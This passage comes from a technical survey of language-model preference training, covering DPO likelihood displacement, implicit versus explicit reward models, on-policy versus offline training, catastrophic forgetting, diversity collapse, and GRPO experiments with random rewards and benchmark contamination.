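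The data may have contributed to the loss of refusals. In most pairs the label showed only which of two refusals scored higher, and choosing the winner at random in those pairs led to similar results. But the run with the SFT term started from the same models, used the same pairs and labels, and did not lose refusals. This is direct evidence that the form of the objective can determine whether a model becomes more or less safe. The comparison did not include PPO, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would have avoided the problem.

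### The squeezing effect

Similarity between the responses helps explain why the preferred one loses probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) offers an explanation for where that probability goes. When a gradient step pushes a token down, it lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and a step of size 1 pushes down the third. The scores change by +0.80, +0.15 and −0.95, and the probabilities become 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The second token loses probability even though the step pushed down only the third.

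Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. It is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely and the model already gave another token a high probability. This is common with offline datasets, because people or other models wrote the responses, and the policy often gives both the chosen and the rejected response a low probability.

In DPO, the upward push on the preferred response can cancel the squeeze. Where the two responses share all the preceding text, the terms proportional to current probability are equal and opposite. Once the responses diverge, the rejected tokens follow different text from the preferred ones, so nothing cancels the squeeze at those positions. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the combined effect over a whole response is more complicated than their single-token analysis.

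Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. During DPO, the preferred responses, the rejected ones and ChatGPT's rephrasings of both all became less likely. They then took the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response and added up the log-probabilities. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). The model was therefore assigning much more probability to its top choices, although the measurement doesn't show which complete answers became more likely.

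The proposed remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable when DPO lowers their probability. Before DPO, the model trained this way won slightly less than half of its comparisons with one that had ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Many rejected responses are reasonable answers that lost to better ones, so teaching a model to write them is less odd than it seems.

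### Implicit and explicit reward models

DPO trains the policy as an implicit reward model, which can also be tested on how well it ranks responses it has never seen. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with the explicit ones used in RLHF, which compute the reward from the hidden embedding. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same pairs and loss.

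Training raises an explicit reward model's score for a new response if the response's hidden embedding is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Since these embeddings reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a good response usually gets a higher score too. An implicit reward depends on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of "Yes" can take probability away from "Sure" at the same position, which lowers the implicit reward of an equally good answer. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed embeddings, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model never does better than chance on pairs of tokens that were absent from training.

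A small experiment trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement, using four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always ranked disagreement above agreement.

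The differences were smaller on real datasets and did not always favour the explicit models. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
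| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | A different maths set | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

An experiment by Razin and colleagues counts against a common explanation for such gaps, that an implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find, in which a route must visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, but could not produce a single valid route, so it had evidently learned to recognise good answers without learning to write them.

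These results show that how a model computes its reward can change what it learns from the same labels. They are weaker evidence that RLHF produces better policies than DPO, because a much more accurate reward model barely improved the policy's average score in experiments by Ivison and colleagues.

### Is the fall harmless?

DPO often improves a model while making the preferred responses less likely, so a fall in their probability is not always a problem. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, found that a few tokens account for much of this fall. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the log-probability of the worst-affected token in a response typically fell by about 10, making that token about 22,000 times less likely. One such token can make a whole response very unlikely while the model's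 behaviour elsewhere hardly changes.

The probability of the preferred response should sometimes fall. If A is preferred to B, but a response C that is not in the training data is better than both, the RLHF optimum can move probability from A to C. For example, if A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2, then with $\beta = 1$, A's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.43. DPO may also move probability to C, but only by chance.

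*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proved that the DPO loss stays the same if the KL penalty in the RLHF objective covers only the responses listed in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, the optimal policy gives every listed response at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some unlisted response has at least as high a reward. DPO training doesn't necessarily reach this policy, but the loss does not rule it out.

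Longer training gives more reason for concern. When Pipano and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise text, 99.63% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. The model's win rate against its starting point fell from 51.8% after one epoch to 34.7% after four. Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, strengthens the regularisation on a response as its probability falls. It did about as well as DPO after one epoch, and its win rate stayed near 51% with longer training. Four epochs could also cause ordinary overfitting, so displacement may not explain all of DPO's decline.

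### DPO-Positive and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to penalise the fall itself. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(s_w - s_l - \beta\lambda\max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right).$$

The penalty is zero unless the preferred response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. When the penalty is active, the step direction changes from $g_w - g_l$ to $(1+\lambda)g_w - g_l$. In the two-parameter example with $\lambda = 1.5$, the preferred response rises by 0.5 instead of falling by 1, but the rejected response stays where it is, and the gap grows by 0.5 instead of 2. Protecting the preferred response can therefore make the model learn the preference more slowly.

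Im and colleagues found a similar trade-off in practice. They compared their own method, N-DPO, with DPO-Positive and with DPO plus an SFT term. N-DPO penalises changes in the combined, length-adjusted probability of the two responses. They trained all the models on UltraFeedback. Each cell below gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the change in average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

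| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 / −2.8 | 21.7 / −3.3 | 9.0 / −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1 / +3.9 | 4.1 / +0.5 | 2.7 / −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 / +0.8 | 15.9 / +1.4 | 4.4 / +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 / −1.0 | 25.0 / +3.0 | 9.9 / +0.7 |

DPO-Positive protected general ability on all three models but did not improve their chat answers. The SFT term seriously damaged Llama's chat answers. A likelihood term pulls the policy toward the preferred responses. In UltraFeedback, other models wrote those responses, and Llama may already have written better ones. In the refusal experiment, by contrast, the model itself wrote the preferred responses, and most of them showed the behaviour the developers wanted. N-DPO did best overall here, though its inventors ran the comparison.

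Data selection avoids this trade-off, but in the refusal experiment it meant discarding at least 85% of the pairs. It also depends on knowing which pairs are harmful for a particular model, since CHES scores come from that model's own embeddings.

### Larger models and on-policy training

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, but displacement has also been reported in a larger one. Pipano and colleagues list Nvidia's report on Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters, among the papers that document it. It is not known whether a model of that size would also lose its refusals. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for methods like DPO.

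Raheja and Pochhi attribute displacement to the limits of offline data. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the refusal experiment wrote their own training responses, although the set stayed fixed once DPO began. A milder form of displacement also occurs in on-policy training with GRPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that pushing down the probability of wrong answers can make the probability of correct answers fall or barely rise.

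This can end in collapse when models learn to use a search engine. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces the problem to wrong attempts that either closely resemble correct ones or are long and improbable, as the analyses of similarity and squeezing would predict. But GRPO, unlike offline DPO, can correct a shift to bad responses once the policy starts to produce them.

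## Why does training on the model's own responses change the result?

On-policy training, in which a reward model scores the policy's new responses, usually gives better results than offline training on a fixed set of responses, even when both methods start from the same preference labels. This is surprising because the reward model learned about human preferences only from those labels, so its scores add no new human judgement.

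### One loss with two sources of responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both offline and on-policy training to isolate the effect of the source of the responses. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled response pairs from four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat. The offline policy trained directly on these pairs. For the on-policy runs, the researchers trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and used it to rank the policy's new responses. Both policies had 770 million parameters.

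On-policy training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain it, because the offline results came from a search over learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths, while the on-policy runs used a single set of hyperparameters. Earlier work had tuned those hyperparameters, but only for summarisation.

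### Coverage, quality and ranking accuracy

An on-policy run produces a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains, which could explain its advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an on-policy run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on the chat data, where it did nearly as well as a policy trained on-policy.

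Training on the same pairs in their original order would reproduce the on-policy run exactly, because the starting model and the loss are the same. So the order matters as well as the content, and a pair seems to help most when the policy that generated it is similar to the one being trained on it. The two policies don't have to match exactly, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm.

Higher-quality responses didn't close the gap either. The researchers trained a policy offline on pairs from a fully trained on-policy model with a very high win rate, but the resulting policy was only slightly better than the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the SFT model, which is where training starts.

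The preference model was better than the offline policy at telling good responses from bad ones, but this is unlikely to explain the result because accuracy did not predict how well a policy wrote. Offline policies that ranked the pairs more accurately did not have noticeably higher win rates. The on-policy models wrote better responses even though they ranked the original pairs correctly less than half the time.

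When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better response in each pair, on-policy training still did better except on the chat data. But with this loss, the shuffled on-policy pairs worked about as well as on-policy training, so wider coverage alone may explain the gap for some losses. The gap shrank slowly as policies grew, and remained at 11 billion parameters.

### When good responses are rare

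On-policy training should matter most when the starting model seldom writes the best responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, using artificial preferences about length. In one task the shortest response was best, and the model rarely wrote very short ones. In another, a response of average length was best, and the model wrote those often.

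In one study, researchers trained policies with PPO and varied how many responses the policy wrote before each round of updates. When these batches were small, the responses always came from a recent version of the policy, but when they were large, many responses were out of date by the time training used them. Using recent responses led to faster learning and shorter answers in one task but made almost no difference in another. The benefit was larger still when the researchers cut most of the responses in the preference data to a short length, so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's output.

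The same pattern appeared in comparisons of offline losses. DPO, which lowers the probability of rejected responses, did much better than SFT on the preferred responses when short answers were best, and about equally well when answers of average length were best. An on-policy version of DPO did better than both offline DPO and PPO on the tasks that favoured short answers. Training on fresh responses and lowering the probability of bad ones therefore seem to be separate advantages that a developer can combine.

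Length is an unusually simple preference, but Tajwar and colleagues also found that fresh responses helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on general instructions. Their results suggest that offline training can be enough when the SFT model already writes responses close to the best ones. This might explain why the gap varied so much between the datasets that Tang and colleagues used, although neither group tested this.

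### Checking may be easier than writing

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with the theoretical argument that the gap should not exist. Like earlier work, it proves that DPO and RLHF are equivalent under ideal conditions. It also uses the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory that processing data can lose information but never create it. A reward model is a processed form of the preference labels, so training on its scores should work no better than training on the labels themselves.

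They then compared on-policy and offline training on a summarisation task, using the DPO loss, the same settings and the same number of steps for both. In the on-policy version, the policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. On-policy training did better by 10 to 12 percentage points, whether they used all or only part of the preference data. A round of on-policy training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without new labels.

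Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations and found each of them incomplete:

- If on-policy training helped by supplying more examples, adding more prompts should help further. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference.
- Reward models might benefit more than policies from a wide mix of training data. But on-policy training still improved the offline policy when every pair in the dataset came from the SFT model.
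- Offline methods might do a worse job of keeping the policy near the reference model. This probably contributes, but adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO had not closed the gap in earlier studies.

One clear difference was that an explicit reward model ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments on chat data. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. This doesn't explain why one kind of reward is easier to learn than the other.

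One explanation is that for many tasks, checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Most readers can tell when a summary has left out the main point, but writing a good summary takes more skill. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple rules, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for what makes a response good. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the labels but don't correspond to any simple rule. Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning therefore has a stronger inductive bias than DPO, even with the same labels. With unlimited data, the difference in results should disappear.

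The theory predicts that on-policy training will lose its advantage when checking a response is no easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this by limiting summaries to two words, which makes writing one almost as simple as judging it. On-policy training then improved the win rate by about one point at most. They also replaced the preferences with a score for how many words a summary shared, in order, with a single human-written reference summary. A model that knew the reference could copy it, so writing would be as easy as checking. On-policy training gave no improvement in this test.

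Both results fit the theory but could have other explanations. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them, and offline training should do better for that reason alone. In the word-matching test, the reward model was never given the reference summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

The route puzzle is harder to reconcile with the theory because Razin and colleagues' implicit reward model learned to recognise valid routes without learning to produce them. This is evidence against the claim that DPO has to learn the harder task. Swamy and colleagues could reply that their gap appears only when data is limited, and that the puzzle supplied enough data. Their best evidence is probably that reward models much smaller than the policy picked good summaries nearly as well as full-sized ones, which suggests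 that judging summaries is fairly simple.

### Forward and reverse KL

Researchers often explain the effects of on-policy training through the direction of the KL divergence. Let $\pi^*$ be the distribution that training aims at. The two directions are

$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\right], \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right].$$

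The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes forward KL from reverse KL by where the samples come from. Forward KL averages over responses from the target, while reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses. SFT on the target's responses minimises forward KL. Maximising the RLHF objective minimises the policy's reverse KL from the RLHF optimum, as the derivation of that optimum showed.

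Suppose the target gives two good responses, A and B, a probability of 0.495 each and a bad response, C, a probability of 0.01. The table compares two imperfect policies.

| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Evenly spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Forward KL is lower for the evenly spread policy. Half of the target's responses are B, so a policy that almost never gives B gets a large penalty, while one that often gives C gets only a small one. Reverse KL is lower for the policy with one peak. That policy rarely gives C, and it gives B so rarely that the missing peak barely affects the average. This is why researchers call forward KL *mode-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking* (a mode is a peak). A policy that matches the target exactly scores zero on both, so the distinction matters only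 when the policy is too limited to match it or training stops early.

### Forgetting

Training a model on a new task can damage its existing skills, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. On the usual account of KL, reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than SFT, because a mode-seeking method might shift probability from the peak that represents old skills to the new one, while SFT should keep some probability on both.

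In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then tested each model on the other tasks, on harder maths and on two safety datasets. One group was trained with GRPO on a correctness reward, a second with SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and a third with SFT on correct answers that the starting model had written itself.

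GRPO improved the target task with little loss on other tasks, while both kinds of SFT caused considerably more loss. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT on the model's own answers, but the model then didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

To explain this, Chen and colleagues simulated training with simple bell curves. The target had an old peak for existing skills and a new peak for the new task, and they measured how much the policy overlapped with each. When the policy was a single bell curve, the result matched the usual account. By the time overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. They then gave the policy two peaks, one of which already matched the old skills. Reverse KL moved the other peak to the new task and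 left the old one largely intact, while forward KL took probability from the policy's old peak, which reduced overlap with the target's old peak by 0.12.

The version with two peaks is probably the better analogy because a language model has many separate skills. The analogy is still limited, since the simulated policy has only five parameters and lacks the shared structure that makes training on one response affect others.

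Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or using software tools, trying dozens of combinations of settings for both SFT and GRPO. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO kept much more of the model's earlier ability. The difference was largest in maths, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss of earlier ability. A KL penalty can't explain the result, because these GRPO runs had none. Chen and colleagues also removed the penalty from GRPO and got similar results in most cases.

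Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and a wrong one, C, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Any policy that never answers C is always correct. Sampling from the model and keeping only the correct answers gives A a probability of 0.625 and B 0.375. This policy has a KL divergence of 0.22 from the starting model, the lowest of any policy that is always correct. If an SFT dataset contains only B, the model has to move to a policy with a divergence of 1.20 for the same accuracy. The researchers proved that, under idealised conditions, on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model.

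Their measurements support the link between forgetting and distance from the starting model. In a small image recognition experiment, the KL divergence between the starting and final models on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. The size of the weight change accounted for at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

### Is the loss or the data responsible?

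SFT and GRPO differ in two main ways. GRPO trains on the policy's own answers, and it makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by comparing four methods on the science questions. One of them, which they call 1–0 Reinforce, is a form of online rejection sampling, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers sampled from the current policy.

| Method | Source of answers | Pushes wrong answers down | Forgetting |
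|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No | Low |
| SimPO | Fixed, from outside the model | Yes | High |
| SFT | Fixed, from outside the model | No | High |

How much the model forgot depended on where the training answers came from, and training the model to make wrong answers less likely had little effect. This contradicts Lai and colleagues' earlier proposal that models forget less with reinforcement learning because they learn from negative examples.

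The image experiment was an even more direct test. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label handwritten even digits with any even digit and odd digits with any odd digit, so 2 was a correct label for an image of a 4. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The task was simple enough for them to calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's existing predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, while SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more.

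Both SFT runs used the same loss, so the extra forgetting came from the labels. The SFT loss need not damage old skills, but it does when the examples require the model to change more than the task requires. The best labels depended on the network's own predictions, so nobody could have prepared them without reference to the model. In that sense, the source of the responses, which is part of the form of the objective, still determines the outcome.

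Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a starting model's own correct answers caused more forgetting than GRPO, even though the argument about A, B and C implies that those answers are the ideal dataset for SFT. A likely reason is that a finite set of answers is only a rough sample of the ideal distribution, and repeated training at a high learning rate can overfit it. In the image experiment, by contrast, the researchers could calculate the ideal labels directly.

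Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting. This agrees with the shuffling experiment, in which responses helped when they came from a recent version of the policy. Developers can therefore get the benefit more efficiently, by generating responses in large batches instead of at every step. Humanline GRPO also worked well with somewhat old responses.

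All of these studies tested models far smaller than current frontier systems. The drop in safety scores under SFT is a loss of existing safeguards, which is a different problem from emergent misalignment.

### Variety of answers

Staying close to the starting model might seem to guarantee that a policy keeps giving varied answers. In practice, reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike. Tajwar and colleagues derived how a single small step changes the score of each response $y$ when every response has its own adjustable score. Up to a constant, with $\eta$ as the learning rate, the changes are

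$$\text{forward KL: } \eta\,\big(\pi^*(y) - \pi_\theta(y)\big), \qquad \text{reverse KL: } \eta\,\pi_\theta(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*]\right].$$

The reverse KL change is proportional to the response's current probability. Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of 0.45 each, and the policy currently gives them 0.10 and 0.01. With $\eta = 1$, forward KL raises their scores by 0.35 and 0.44, so the rarer answer gains slightly more. Reverse KL raises them by 0.33 and 0.06. The gap between their scores therefore widens at first under reverse KL, even though the two answers are equally good and the policy could in principle match the target. If the run stops early, the policy may still favor the answer that was more common at the start.

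This suggests that developers could keep answers varied by switching the direction of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2025) disputes this, arguing that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how differences in reward compare with differences in reference probability. Under the formula for the RLHF optimum, if two correct answers have the same reward and the reference model makes one 100 times as likely as the other, the ratio stays at 100 to 1 for every value of $\beta$. If they start out equally likely but one has a reward 0.2 higher, then with $\beta = 0.04$ it becomes about 150 times as likely as the other. In both cases, even a perfectly optimized policy gives the same answer almost every time.

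The two arguments are compatible because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the outcome that training moves toward, while the analysis of single steps describes how training moves toward it. A developer who wants varied responses may therefore have to change that outcome as well as the steps.

Loss of variety may also reduce accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026), models trained with RLVR on maths problems improved for a while and then abruptly got much worse. This happened in two model families with GRPO, with two of its variants (DAPO and GSPO), and with GRPO plus a penalty based on either KL or Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. Huang and colleagues think the models had lost all but one of their *strategies*, or ways of solving a problem. They define a strategy as a group of responses that training tends to make more or less likely together, and in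 a test these groups matched recognisable solution methods fairly well.

They proved, under several assumptions, that GRPO and the two variants concentrate probability on a single strategy for each problem. They also derived a minimum number of strategies that a model needs to stay accurate, and they attributed the collapse to the conflict between these two results. The argument for concentration is easier to accept than the rest, because a model could presumably stay accurate with only one good method for each problem.

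Their remedy, Mesh Learning, adds a term to the objective that keeps the strategies in balance. Another model first suggests four solution methods for each training problem, and the policy attempts the problem with each. For each method $i$, $g_i$ is the average gain in log-probability of its correct responses since training began. With $m$ methods, the penalty is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\text{uniform}\,\|\,p\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{g_j}}.$$

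If all four methods have gained equally, the penalty is zero. If one has gained 2 and the others nothing, its share $p_i$ is 0.71 and the others have about 0.10 each. The penalty then pushes the leading method's gain down and the other three up until all four are equal. Raising all four by the same amount doesn't change the penalty, so it doesn't hinder general improvement.

The table shows Qwen3-4B's percentage accuracy on two maths competitions (AIME), a broader set of maths problems, and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

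| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3 | 40.0 | 82.2 | 42.3 |
| GRPO with JS penalty | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.8 | 44.8 |
| GRPO with suggested methods | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 37.8 |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

The control in the fourth row uses the same suggested methods and reward as Mesh Learning but leaves out the balancing term. It does no better than ordinary GRPO, so Mesh Learning's gain comes from the change to the objective. Mesh Learning also kept a large lead when each model had 128 attempts at a problem, as we would expect if it had preserved more ways of solving the problem.

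The gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, at 1.6 to 3.4 points over the best alternative, and each AIME competition has only 30 problems. The balancing term also depends on which method the model was asked to use for each response. That information comes from another model, not the correctness check, so the experiment doesn't hold the training signal completely fixed.

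## Can clipping and averaging change behaviour on their own?

One strict test of whether the form of the objective matters is to assign rewards at random, regardless of the model's response. If the model still changes in a consistent direction, something other than the reward must be responsible. Researchers have run this test with GRPO several times since 2025. They agree that scores sometimes rise a great deal, but disagree about whether clipping is the cause. There is clearer evidence that the way GRPO averages over tokens and responses can make wrong answers longer, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

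### Why random rewards should teach nothing

Suppose every response has a 50% chance of a reward of 1, whatever it contains. If the model is good, most of the rewarded responses will be correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) points out that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which penalises the unrewarded responses. Most of those will be correct too, so the random reward doesn't itself favour correct responses.

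The advantages in a group always add up to zero. With random rewards, no response is more likely than another to get a high advantage, so each one's expected advantage is also zero. The advantage $A$ is independent of the response as well, so without clipping the expected gradient splits into two factors:

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\rho_t] = 0.$$

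When rewards are assigned by coin toss, a single update still changes the model. If four responses get rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the optimiser makes the first and third more likely. The next coin tosses reward other responses, so training without clipping is a random walk. It can end far from its starting point, but on average it moves in no particular direction.

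### How clipping can favour likely tokens

Clipping matters only once the policy has moved away from the snapshot that generated the responses. The policy moves because developers usually generate a large batch of responses and split it into several updates. Shao and colleagues generated 1,024 responses at a time and used 128 per update, so the policy had already moved by the second of the eight updates.

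Suppose the limit is 20% and a token's ratio has risen above 1.2. If its response has a positive advantage, the clip removes the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the gradient remains and pushes the token back down. These two pushes used to cancel on average, and now only the downward one is left. Below 0.8 the opposite happens. Writing $\mu$ for the probability of a positive advantage times its average size, Shao and colleagues derived the expected gradient for a token:

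$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t < 1-\epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\epsilon \le \rho_t \le 1+\epsilon, \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho_t & \text{if } \rho_t > 1+\epsilon. \end{cases}$$

So the clip pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but it restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones when they rise. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can rise freely. A token at 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, and above that the push is downward on average. The unlikely token also needs only a small change to reach its limit. If the other tokens' scores stay fixed, its score has to rise by only 0.19, whereas the likely token's score has to fall by 0.98 to reach its lower limit of 0.68. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping stops rare behaviour from becoming more common and so concentrates the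 policy on what it already does often.

### Large gains on Qwen models

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with GRPO and no KL penalty. Random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Changing the chance of a random reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1% also produced large gains, though at different speeds.

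The model's way of answering also changed. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it couldn't run any, and these answers were right much more often than those without code. After training with random rewards, which didn't depend on whether an answer contained code, the share with code rose to 95.6%.

To test the role of clipping, the researchers either switched it off or removed its effect by changing one of two batch sizes so that each batch of responses was used for only one update. On average, runs improved meaningfully with clipping but not under any of these three changes. Switching the clip off made training erratic, though some of those runs still reached high accuracy. The runs with changed batch sizes were stable, but they made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to drift. These results suggest that clipping made the gain more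 dependable in this setup, but not that a gain requires clipping.

Random rewards generally failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and often hurt them. This fits the idea that training amplified existing habits, because a model's common habits can lead to less accurate answers. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of those were right, compared with 40% of its answers in plain language. Shao and colleagues originally offered clipping bias as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 revision, they present clipping bias as the explanation.

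### Low baselines and memorised problems

Part of the 21.4-point gain comes from a poor starting score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does best when it sees the bare question, without the usual template. They suspect its developers pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers. The table compares the model's MATH-500 accuracy, in percent, with and without further training. The figure for the bare question comes from Liu and colleagues and the others from Shao and colleagues.

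| What the model sees | Further training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | None | 49.4 |
| Default prompt, with an answer that starts by proposing Python | None | 64.4 |
| Meaningless Latin text before the question | None | 68.8 |
| Bare question | None | 69.0 |
| Default prompt | Random rewards | 70.8 |
| Default prompt | Correct rewards | 78.5 |

With a suitable prompt, the untrained model was almost as accurate as the one trained on random rewards. Random rewards therefore probably taught it little maths and mostly changed how it responded to an unsuitable prompt. Training on correct rewards raised its accuracy well above any of the untrained scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu have criticised the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat showing the model a few solved examples,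 which requires no training.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the more serious problem that Qwen models had probably been pretrained on the test questions. When given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark from May 2025, Qwen's scores fell to 0% and 2%.

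Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on arithmetic problems newly generated by a program. Correct rewards improved it steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. They concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from contamination, meaning test problems in the pretraining data. Shao and colleagues' own results support this, since the gains from random and other uninformative rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after all their models were released.

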